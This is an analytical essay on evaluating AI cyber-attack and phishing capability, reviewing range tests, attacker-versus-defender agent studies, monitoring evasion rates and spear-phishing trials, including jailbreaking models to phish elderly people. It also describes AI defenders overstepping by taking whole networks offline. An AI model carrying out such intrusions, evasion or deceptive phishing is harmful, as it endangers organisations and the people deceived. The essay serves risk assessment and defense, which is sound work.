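The error undermines any claim that the models can break into such a network from outside, because they could skip that step. The cost figures are also incomplete, since the $168 doesn't include the cost of getting a foothold. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, partly because the models had carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. "End-to-end" is too strong, because the attack could begin partway through.

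The evidence about what happens after a break-in is much stronger. Starting without a login, the models had to get past the internal controls and take over the research systems, and they did so every time. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have faced the same misconfigured router and still failed every attempt, so the mistake alone didn't make the range easy. The comparison with the spring ranges also still holds, and may be fairer than AISI intended, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also gave the model initial access.

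The error arguably made the test more realistic, since real administrators misconfigure routers too. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with expert help, and evidently nobody caught the mistake before the runs. But one accident in one range doesn't show how often companies make the same mistake, so it can't support an estimate of how many are exposed. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will address the question more directly by testing a start outside the network and a start with a foothold separately.

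The accounting firm has more reason to worry about the foothold result, because its attacker has already bought a password. But Zero Energy tested only the advantage of having a position inside the network, which is different from having a password.

### The same model on a different target

The ranges differ in many ways, and AISI ran them with very different models, so comparing them can't show how much any single choice matters. Comparisons that use the same model come closer to isolating the effect of one choice.

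GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, which OpenAI used because the original could no longer distinguish between strong models. The size of the original set is unclear. OpenAI's system card describes 41 flaws, while MindFort, a security vendor, counts 20 across 13 stable releases of Chrome, so anyone comparing scores should check which flaws produced them.

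The 61-point drop fits OpenAI's suspicion about old flaws in the training data, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

For harm estimates, the right score depends on the victim's software. The model's memory of old flaws inflates its ExploitBench score as a measure of skill, and the 39 percent is the safer guide for a victim with current software. But an attacker would be using the same model, with the same memory, so correcting for that memory would understate the harm to a victim whose browser is a year out of date. Neither score measures how well the model finds unknown flaws, since both versions of the test use known ones.

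An easier test can also miss a difference that appears on a harder target. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, which are programs that supply a model with tools and organize its work. One was CyAgent, an existing scaffold, and the other was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built to coordinate several copies of a model on a long task. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 45.9 percent of the time with CyAgent and 48.6 percent with ARTEMIS, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On a live university network, it scored 19.4 points with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS.

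Persistence probably explains much of this. CyAgent stopped on its own in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working through the ten hours that counted. A short task on a single machine gives a model little chance to benefit from persistence. Someone who saw only the Cybench scores would conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered, and would underestimate what an attacker could do with GPT-5.

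### Tests on real networks and real code

Using a live system as the target removes the worry that the test's designers made it too easy. Lin and colleagues used the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and the AI agents carried out a penetration test, an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them.

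Nobody had planted the weaknesses. The university scanned for flaws every month, set deadlines for fixing them and enforced strict patching. Its more sensitive systems had extra controls such as intrusion detection. Each human participant received an account with a student's permissions.

The better of two ARTEMIS configurations, which combined models from several companies, placed second overall. It reported 11 weaknesses, 9 of which were genuine. The scoring formula added points for technical difficulty to points for severity, but difficulty has little to do with harm. When ranked on severity alone, ARTEMIS is still second, with 54 points against 64 for the best professional.

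An auditor would still find several assumptions to record. Most of the machines ran Unix-based systems and only a few ran Windows, so the network was a poor model of a typical office. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, a member of the university's IT department monitored the network, and the rules prohibited destructive actions. The score counted weaknesses rather than completed attacks, so the results don't measure how much damage an intruder would have done.

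The human results also help in assessing marginal risk. All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them system or administrator access. The network was therefore already open to anyone who could hire a competent attacker, and AI mainly lowered the price. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The study's ranking of agents against people is out of date because its models are from 2025 and now far behind, but its description of a real network is less dated.

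In weekly hackathons in 2026, teams from nine UK government organizations used recent AI models to search their public source code for weaknesses. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government's case study of the trial, reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. That excludes the cost of staff time, though staff did much of the work. On one team, a person checked every line of the output and removed false alarms.

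The findings included critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own programs on government systems. All of the critical ones have since been fixed, and the government found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. Some were less serious than they looked because another control already blocked the attack. In one case, the AI agent lowered its own rating after working out that a backup mechanism was in place. Tests on code often make flaws look more serious than they are, because a flaw is harmful only if the running system exposes it, and the code alone may not show that.

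The trial tested open code, so the models could read everything. This overstates the danger to organizations that keep their code private. But the open code had been through extensive checks before publication, so private code may contain more mistakes, in which case the trial understates the danger. The government plans to extend the trial to closed systems. That should show which effect is larger.

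Tests on real targets can't measure what share of the weaknesses a model finds. When designers plant ten flaws and a model finds six, its success rate is 60 percent. Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain in the government's code or the university's network, so 407 findings could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Live tests are good evidence that a model finds things that matter, but they can't replace tests with planted flaws because they are poor evidence of how much it misses.

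### Giving each finding a retest date

In April 2026, it was reasonable to object that AISI's targets were too weak for its results to show a danger to well-defended companies, and AISI was the first to raise this objection. By December the objection no longer held in that form, because newer models had beaten Zero Energy, a network with much stronger controls. This surprised the people who built it. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive Henry de Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

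The April objection was sound. The Last Ones is as weakly defended now as it was then, and AISI's December report covers only three OpenAI models, so it doesn't show whether Claude Mythos Preview could have beaten Zero Energy. But we can no longer infer from "this model hasn't shown it can attack a hardened network" that "models can't". To prevent that inference, the register entry should name the model, the date, the token budget and the scaffold.

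A failure should also have a retest date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. Even at that rate, the length grows by more than half in three months and by a factor of about 2.4 in six. Three months is therefore a reasonable default for retesting, and a failure more than six months old is weak evidence about the best current model.

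Scheduled checks aren't enough on their own. A newer version of a model, under the same name, completed Cooling Tower within about a month, so anyone waiting for the next product launch would have missed it. A better scaffold can also improve results without any change to the model, as ARTEMIS did for GPT-5. An entry for the April result might read: "Claude Mythos Preview, first version, did not complete Cooling Tower with 100 million tokens. Check again by July 2026, or as soon as anyone reports a new version, a larger budget or a better scaffold."

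Some objections to Zero Energy still stand in December. Nobody has shown that the models can beat a version where a security team responds, the attacker starts outside the network, or the company depends on cloud services. The first two objections should get early retest dates, because AISI has said it will build ranges that test them. No such test is scheduled for cloud services, so that objection will stand until someone runs one. Because it rests on a lack of evidence, it should reassure people less the longer it goes untested while models improve.

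The opposite danger is that people will dismiss every limitation on the grounds that it will soon be out of date. A retest date is only a reminder to test again, so if nobody has done so by then, the entry should change to "unknown", not to "the model can do it".

Successful attacks should also be reported with dates. Zero Energy ran software from before September 2026, and an attack that works on that software may fail once its makers fix the flaws the attack depends on. Defenders can use the same models to find those flaws first, as the British teams did. Analysts who still rely on the December result for an estimate in mid-2027 should state whether anyone has repeated it on updated machines.

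## Checking for defenders who notice and respond

No security team was watching AISI's Zero Energy network. Reports on other cyber tests often include a similar caveat that there were no active defenders. That caveat can mean that the network kept no logs, that nothing in the logs triggered an alert, that nobody read the alerts, or that the attacker lost nothing by being noticed. Each affects the measured success rate differently, so each needs its own row in a register.

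### Four meanings of "no defenders"

Logs record events on a network, such as logins and new connections. If nobody would respond to them, an attack usually succeeds as often with logs as without them. But without logs, researchers can't find out afterward what a defender could have seen. Leaving logs out can also make a test too hard, because attackers can steal information from logs. In one of the experiments below, an AI attacker found a newly changed password in the monitoring system's records.

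Alerts come from software that picks suspicious events out of the logs, so a network can record every step of an attack and still raise no alert. A test without alerts overstates the harm to a company with good alerts, but may be roughly accurate for a small firm. Researchers who kept the logs can often run detection software on them later to see when the first alert would have come.

Alerts that nobody reads don't change the success rate either, but their timing shows how long a defender would have had to respond. If the first alert came 30 minutes into a four-hour attack, a defender would have had three and a half hours. The accounting firm's alerts may go unread every night, when its software is running but its staff are asleep.

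Finally, being noticed may have no consequences for the attacker, as in AISI's April ranges. The measured success rate is then too high for any target whose defenders would have responded. Counting every noisy run as a failure would overcorrect, because a model penalized for noise might have found a quieter route.

### The same networks with and without defenders

The most direct way to measure what a defender contributes is to run the same attack with and without one. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with AI agents on both sides. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers who can't send their data to an outside cloud.

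The first comparisons used two practice networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Each attack lasted 60 minutes, and the score was the number of flags captured. The researchers placed defenders in three ways:

- **Chokepoint:** one defender protected a single machine on a route the attacker might take.
- **Per-machine:** every machine had its own defender, and the defenders did not coordinate.
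- **Central manager:** one defender had full control of every machine.

| Defender | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Chokepoint: web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| Chokepoint: database server | Not tested | 20 of 30 |
| Chokepoint: employee's machine | Not tested | 20 or 21 of 30 |
| Per-machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Central manager | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

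The two defender models got the same results except for one flag. Protecting a single machine helped little, because the attacker could use another machine with the same weakness. The defender on the database server made no difference, since the attacker never reached the databases. With Opus defending the larger network, the central manager cost $1.31, compared with $63 for thirty separate defenders.

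The researchers then used two larger ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military, government and business clients. The enterprise range models a technology company, and the military range models a healthcare provider and a government agency. The score was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Range | Defender | Duration | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
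| Enterprise | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, four listed sessions | 4 to 22 h each | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

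The military range began with 15 known machines, and the count of 16 includes others that the attacker discovered.

On the enterprise range, using alias2-mini as the defender did not change the outcome. It noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours, but it never changed the passwords the attacker was relying on, and after four hours it locked itself out. Opus did change passwords, and the attack took almost three times as long, but the attacker still gained control of the company's account system because Opus had left default passwords on the monitoring software.

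Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize the results by saying that attacker success fell to between 0 and 55 percent. The upper figure appears to be six enterprise machines out of eleven. The range leaves out the enterprise run with alias2-mini and all the chokepoint results.

Even the drop from eleven machines to six is weak evidence. The attacker also took only six in the first undefended session, partly because some workstations crashed, and the researchers used the undefended session with eleven for their comparison. On the military range, they compared several undefended sessions totaling about 48 hours with single defended runs of about seven and five hours. The attacker took at least three machines in every undefended session they list, so taking zero in a defended run is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the totals suggest.

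The defender's contribution to the result is also unclear in the military run with alias2-mini. The model monitored the wrong part of the network, put its blocking rules on its own machine and never detected the attacker. The paper attributes the result mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were already in place.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each of 16 defended combinations on the smaller networks and only four defended runs on the larger ranges. They acknowledge that the defenders' behavior varies and that single runs are not enough.

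### Advantages the defenders had

All the defenders had administrator access. On the larger ranges they also had information about the network's layout, access to its monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. A company's own security staff would normally have the same access and information, but the head start is less realistic because companies rarely know that an attack is about to begin.

On the smaller networks, the defenders were told only that an attack was coming soon. They finished their initial hardening within 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed at least 22 minutes to capture a flag, so noticing the attacker hardly mattered. The perfect scores are mostly evidence of the value of securing machines early. A firm could do the same work a month before an attack, so hardening belongs in the register under target configuration. The Opus run on the military range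 is better evidence of detection and response. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, although the defender had also tightened the firewalls beforehand.

The researchers had told the defenders on the smaller networks to keep services running. On the 30-machine network, the per-machine and central defenders made every server unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but it would also have kept employees from using the servers. The score didn't reflect that because it counted only flags.

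The attacker's behavior also favored the defenders. The researchers told it to be stealthy, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords so noisily that the researchers think their results overestimate detection. Adding a defender can also help the attacker. In one experiment, the two agents shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. An auditor should check whether the two sides could reach each other's files.

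The paper declares no competing interests, but six of its nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and the other three work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that ranges need AI defenders. To its credit, the paper describes alias2-mini's failures in detail. But the larger scenarios aren't public, so the most realistic results would be hard for anyone else to check.

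### When defenders have to keep services running

An earlier study by some of the same researchers did measure whether services stayed up. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 attack-and-defense matches. In each match, two AI teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Claude Sonnet 4 played every role. With two teams per match, the study produced 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

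Attackers broke in 28.3 percent of the time. The defenders' success rate depended on how the researchers defined success:

| Definition of a successful defense | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Also kept every service fully available | 23.9% |
| Also kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only under the loosest definition of success. Some fixed a flaw but broke something else by changing unrelated settings. Under the same availability rule, the perfect scores on the 30-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* would have counted as failures.

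The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that attack and defense are equally hard. With so few matches, the results under the strictest definition are compatible with anything from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30.

The 15.2 percent is the share of machines that were completely defended, 7 of 46. Attackers got into 13 machines and failed to get into the other 33, but a defense counted as complete only if the defender had also fixed something. Some of the 7 defenders may have faced an attacker that never found the flaw.

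The researchers sometimes had to redirect the agents, which makes the results less informative about AI working alone. The platform that hosted the matches closed in June 2025, so nobody can repeat them there with newer models.

### Twenty runs on two networks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 more runs on the enterprise and military ranges. In each run, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating one of five hacking groups linked to governments. It imitated each group once against each of the two defender models on each range.

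The attacker compromised the enterprise range in all ten runs, taking between 2 and 12 machines. It took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus and 9.8 against alias2-mini. All ten military runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

Quick detection didn't predict a good outcome. The fastest detection came after about eight minutes, in the run where the attacker took 12 machines. The paper's text gives three runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker, while its table lists four, including a military run with no losses. Preparation seems to have mattered more, especially changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack.

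Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout determined the outcome, because the military range was divided into segments that kept the attacker at the edge. The results differed sharply between the ranges, but the comparison covers only two networks, which also differed in other ways.

Every run also had a defender with a 30-minute head start, so the study has no undefended control group. The undefended sessions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used the same two ranges, but with different instructions and time limits. They suggest that defenders helped on the military range, but they don't show how much.

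### How good real monitoring is

The defenders in these studies were AI agents in practice networks, so a working company's monitoring may detect attacks faster or slower than they did. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test closer to normal operations. For two weeks, staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's cloud platform. The copy contained no real data, but its defenses and detection systems exactly matched the live platform's. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access.

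The models found a previously unknown five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

"The network was monitored" could therefore describe a company that would have received no warnings or one that would have received several. It is more useful to know which kind of monitoring was in place and what it flagged. AISI doesn't report how quickly the advanced system raised its alerts or whether they would have led anyone to stop the attack in time. The attacks may also have been easier to spot on a staging copy than among the normal activity on a busy live system. The basic alerting system is probably the closer comparison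 for the accounting firm.

How much an attacker gains from weak monitoring also depends on how well the attacker can avoid detection. On Irregular's evasion tasks, the average success rate was 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra reached 100 percent in the other two skill areas. This suggests that evasion has improved more slowly than the ability to break in, at least between these two models.

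The 52 percent isn't the chance that a company would miss an attack, because Irregular doesn't describe the monitoring in these tasks and a real attack may have to avoid detection several times. If it had to do so five times, with an independent 52 percent chance each time, it would have only about a 4 percent chance of staying hidden throughout. But the models apparently didn't need any special skill at evasion against the basic alerting system in AISI's test.

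### Limits on defensive AI

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect better models to help attackers and defenders equally, since both can use the same ones. Dave Chismon of the UK's NCSC disagrees in *One does not simply defend agentically*, arguing that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that an attacker's AI can tell whether a break-in worked, while defenders often have no clear sign of success. A quiet network might be safe or might contain an intruder that nobody has noticed. Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty update or firewall rule can stop the business from operating. Chismon thinks a person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. For some board members, an outage caused by a defensive mistake is much like one caused by an attack.

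The experiments contain several examples of the problem, including the unreachable servers, the services that broke during the contest and the defender that locked itself out. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a company would still need evidence of that before letting one act alone.

The argument is weaker for small actions that are easy to undo. NCSC offers a framework for judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the accounting firm, blocking one unfamiliar internet address would affect few people and take a minute to reverse. Changing every password during tax season could stop work for a day. AI can also help without changing anything on a live system. For example, it can improve threat detection, which is one of the uses in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

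A realistic defender may also spot an attack quickly but be unable to act until a person approves the response. Attacks can progress quickly during that wait. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC warned in July that AI can cut the time some attack activities take from weeks to minutes. A test that lets an AI defender act without approval would therefore understate the harm to a company that requires approval.

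### Choosing a defended comparison

If a test adds a defender and the attacker does worse, the cause could be better detection, a faster response or greater authority to act. An auditor should look for runs that change these separately. For the accounting firm, a useful set might be:

| Run | Detection | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Basic alerts | Next working morning | Block one account or address |
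| Better detection | Advanced monitoring | Next working morning | Block one account or address |
| Faster response | Basic alerts | 15 minutes | Block one account or address |
| More authority | Basic alerts | Next working morning | Disconnect machines and change all passwords |
| All three | Advanced monitoring | 15 minutes | Disconnect machines and change all passwords |

The last run is necessary because the improvements may work only in combination. A faster response doesn't help if the basic system never raises an alert, and better detection may not help if nobody checks the alerts until morning.

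Researchers can often compare detection systems with little effort by running them on saved logs from the same attack. To test the effects of a defender's response time and authority, they need new runs, because an attacker changes course when a defender interferes. For example, after Opus blocked it on the military range, the attacker spent six hours looking for another way through.

The response times should be realistic for the company in question. If an attack began at 6 p.m. and took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run time on Zero Energy, staff arriving at 9 a.m. would have less than half an hour to stop it. An attack as fast as the model's quickest run would finish before midnight.

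Every run should start with the same software updates and passwords, so that early hardening doesn't count as detection. If defenders get a head start, researchers should add a run in which the defender secures the network and then leaves. They should also measure whether ordinary services keep working, since otherwise a defender can get a perfect score by shutting everything down.

Ten runs per condition would reveal only a large effect. If the attacker won all ten undefended runs and five of ten defended ones, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. If it won seven defended runs, that chance would be about 21 percent.

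If no suitable comparison exists, the register should record that the undefended result probably overstates the harm to companies that respond to attacks, by an unknown amount. It would be a mistake to estimate that amount by multiplying a success rate by the 55 percent from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. That figure depends on one defended run and a favorable choice of baseline, and the attacker was a much weaker model than the ones AISI tested in December.

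## Checking how people are assumed to behave in fraud and phishing studies

A criminal who can't break into the accounting firm's network can try to deceive its staff. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. An auditor can look up how a server was configured, but can learn how people respond only by observing them. Most researchers have observed only one step in a long process.

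### From message to loss

Suppose the criminal emails the firm's bookkeeper a link to a fake login page. For the fraud to succeed, the email has to get past the spam filter, and the bookkeeper has to open it, click the link and enter a password. If the firm also requires a code from a phone, the criminal has to get that too. The criminal then has to use the account to trigger a payment, and the bank has to release the money and fail to recover it.

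Most phishing trials measure only clicks, so using a click rate to estimate harm means making assumptions about every other step. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes one of the few trials that went further, in an educational organization. Of the 684 people who received AI-written emails, 66 percent opened them, 12.7 percent clicked and 5.1 percent entered data. Counting each click as a stolen password would have overstated the damage by a factor of about two and a half, even before accounting for attacks that a login code or a bank might have stopped.

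### Simulated victims

A simulated victim is a language model or script that plays the person an attacker is trying to deceive. OpenAI created two widely used tests with simulated victims. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has an imaginary $100. In the version in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the victim also has instructions to use the money rationally. The score is the average amount paid. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret word without realizing that's the goal, and the score is the share of conversations in which it succeeds.

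Tests in which a model plays the victim are cheap and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk. Researchers still use them to study whole scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a November study of scams in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives, models play both scammer and victim in every conversation. But the victim is often a single model with a single set of instructions. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) acknowledges that real people's susceptibility varies with age, financial literacy and technical familiarity.

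An average payment also doesn't show how many victims pay. A MakeMePay score of $10 could mean that every victim pays $10 or that one in ten pays $100, and a criminal would approach those two populations very differently.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests, including two from OpenAI, on the same fifteen models. If the tests measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank the models similarly. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

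Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, so a model that declined to play a con artist looked unpersuasive. The right figure depends on whether the attacker can get around refusals, as with OpenAI's biology scores for Astra. An auditor therefore needs the score both with refusals included and with them excluded.

Two 2026 studies help show how closely simulated victims resemble real ones, although neither ran the same scam on both. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried MakeMePay on people. They assigned each of 274 US adults to one of three persuasion scenarios, with GPT-4o as the persuader. The odds of paying the con artist were about 85 percent lower than the odds of giving to a charity in a parallel scenario. Among participants who had no special training, those who did pay gave $60.82 on average,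 five times the study's hourly wage, so they probably weren't treating the money as their own.

Fan and colleagues also gave half the participants an interactive lesson in how language models learn. The lesson cut the odds of persuasion by 42 percent across the three scenarios. A simulated victim with fixed instructions can't represent a population that learns unless someone updates the instructions.

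Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated people's responses with published results from 15 studies of real people. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models weren't reliably better. On the tests of behavior, a simulation scores 50 if a change that affected real people makes no difference to the simulated ones.

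Some setups scored above 95 on individual behavior tests, but the scoring formula rewards large simulated effects even when the effect on real people was small. To score that high, simulated people must be more than 60 times as likely to act in one version of a scenario as in the other. A very high score may mean that the model got the direction of the effect right but exaggerated its size. None of the 30 tests involves a scam, so the study is indirect evidence about fraud victims. Still, it gives little reason to trust a simulated payment rate as an estimate of a real one.

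### Recruited participants

The best-known trial with real people is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing means tailoring a message to its recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

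| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54 percent for AI is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 71 percent. The setup also made the attack easier. Participants had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which helped the AI tool find the right person online, and they were expecting emails from strangers. However, 41 participants neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week. Some of them may never have seen the email, so the rate among people who read it could be higher.

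Many email programs blocked the original spam message, so Heiding and colleagues reworded it until all the programs they tested accepted it. The 12 percent is therefore the click rate for spam that had been edited to pass the filters. Real spam would probably have done worse, so the trial may understate AI's advantage over it.

To estimate profit from clicks, the researchers assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that clicks lead to successful attacks as often as website visits lead to purchases. That purchase rate, taken from marketing, ranges from 0.6 percent for real estate to 7.9 percent for food and drink, with a median of 2.35 percent. For an attacker who could otherwise earn US wages, the estimated profit from fully automated phishing ranges from a loss of $11 an hour to a gain of $310. The click rate is the same throughout, so the whole range comes from differences in how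 often shoppers buy. The researchers note that criminals' figures may differ, and that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money.

The trial was published again in a journal in June 2026, as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates. A citation dated 2026 may therefore refer to results from 2024 models.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve people clicked, which is 11 percent of the volunteers or 4.5 percent of the 268 emails, so a comparison with another trial has to use the same denominator for both.

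The paper calls those twelve people "compromised", although they only opened a link. It also has no group that received human-written emails, so it can't show how much AI added. Nor does the lower click rate show that older people are harder to fool than students, since the 2024 emails were far more personal. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers may have been unusually wary because they had signed up for a study of emails and then received several within days.

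Click rates don't measure whether victims lose money. In a follow-up interview, one of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, described almost losing money in a recent real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. A trial that measured only clicks would have counted that scam as a success.

Some scams build trust over days, which a trial of single emails would miss. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with a human partner and an AI partner who followed the same romance-scam instructions. At the end, 46 percent complied with a request from the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human. However, complying with a request in an experiment is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

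Researchers sometimes study phishing without deceiving anyone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious emails looked, because sending tailored attacks to real targets raised ethical concerns. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew they were judging simulated phishing. Both methods can show which message looks more convincing, but people studying an email for warning signs don't behave like a bookkeeper hurrying through an inbox.

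### People at their normal work

Field trials come closer to the bookkeeper's situation. The largest trial of AI-personalized phishing, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. The trial was part of mandatory security training, so the researchers didn't ask for consent, but the university required them to warn staff that phishing exercises were coming, though not exactly when.

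| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, personalized | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Hand-written, personalized | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI-written, generic | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Hand-written, generic | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0 percent for the AI-personalized emails because it divides those clicks by emails sent, while its other rates use emails delivered. This inconsistency has little effect and matters less than who received which email.

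Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. But they could personalize emails only for staff with information online, and 86 percent of those who got generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent across six subgroups and averaged about 5.9 percent. The click rate for personalized emails was about 1.8 times that average. The effect is still clear, but part of the apparent tripling seems to come from comparing different kinds of employee. For example, staff with no information online may include more people who rarely use their accounts.

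Extra information about the target didn't make the AI's phishing emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, and the models tended to write vaguer emails when given detailed profiles. So the assumption that people are easier targets when more is known about them can be wrong, at least for these models.

The researchers had put their server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, which would normally make a trial overstate harm. But when they tested the filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, so bypassing it made almost no difference at that university. The click rate was probably lower because staff had been warned and regularly trained, and because the emails came from small models that an attacker could run privately. The hand-written emails suggest how much better a stronger model might do, although with only 99 of them, their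 true click rate could be between about 17 and 34 percent.

The story used in a phishing email can affect click rates as much as who or what wrote it. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, AI-written emails on a timely topic got clicks from 17.6 percent of recipients, while those on a common phishing theme got clicks from only 1 person in 216. An estimate based on one story therefore can't represent AI-written phishing in general.

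Employers also limit which attacks researchers can try. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month trial, with no AI involved, in which a company sent simulated phishing to 14,733 employees. The company canceled one test, which imitated fraud in the chief executive's name, because it caused confusion. Such attacks can be among the most expensive for a firm, so field trials may provide the least evidence about the attacks where a single success does the most damage.

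The main trials differ in nearly every condition that affects a click:

| Trial | People | What they expected | Filtering | AI click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 paid recruits | Marketing emails | Control email reworded to pass | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 older volunteers | A study about emails | Not mentioned | 11% of people |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 university staff | Phishing training | Sender approved in advance | 10.4% |

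For the accounting firm, the university trial is the best starting point, because its subjects were employees who had other things to do. But none of the three trials measured what happens after someone clicks. The click rate an analyst picks could matter less than whether the firm requires a login code and whether a second person has to approve payments.

### A fraud test with no victim

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how much a model helps a criminal with romance scams, CEO impersonation or identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities or documents, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up. At each stage they gave the model two prewritten prompts. A second model graded every answer from 1 (a refusal)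 to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost alone).

Of 20,088 graded answers from fourteen models, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2 for actionability, meaning they contained nothing a criminal could use directly. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models offered minimal practical help.

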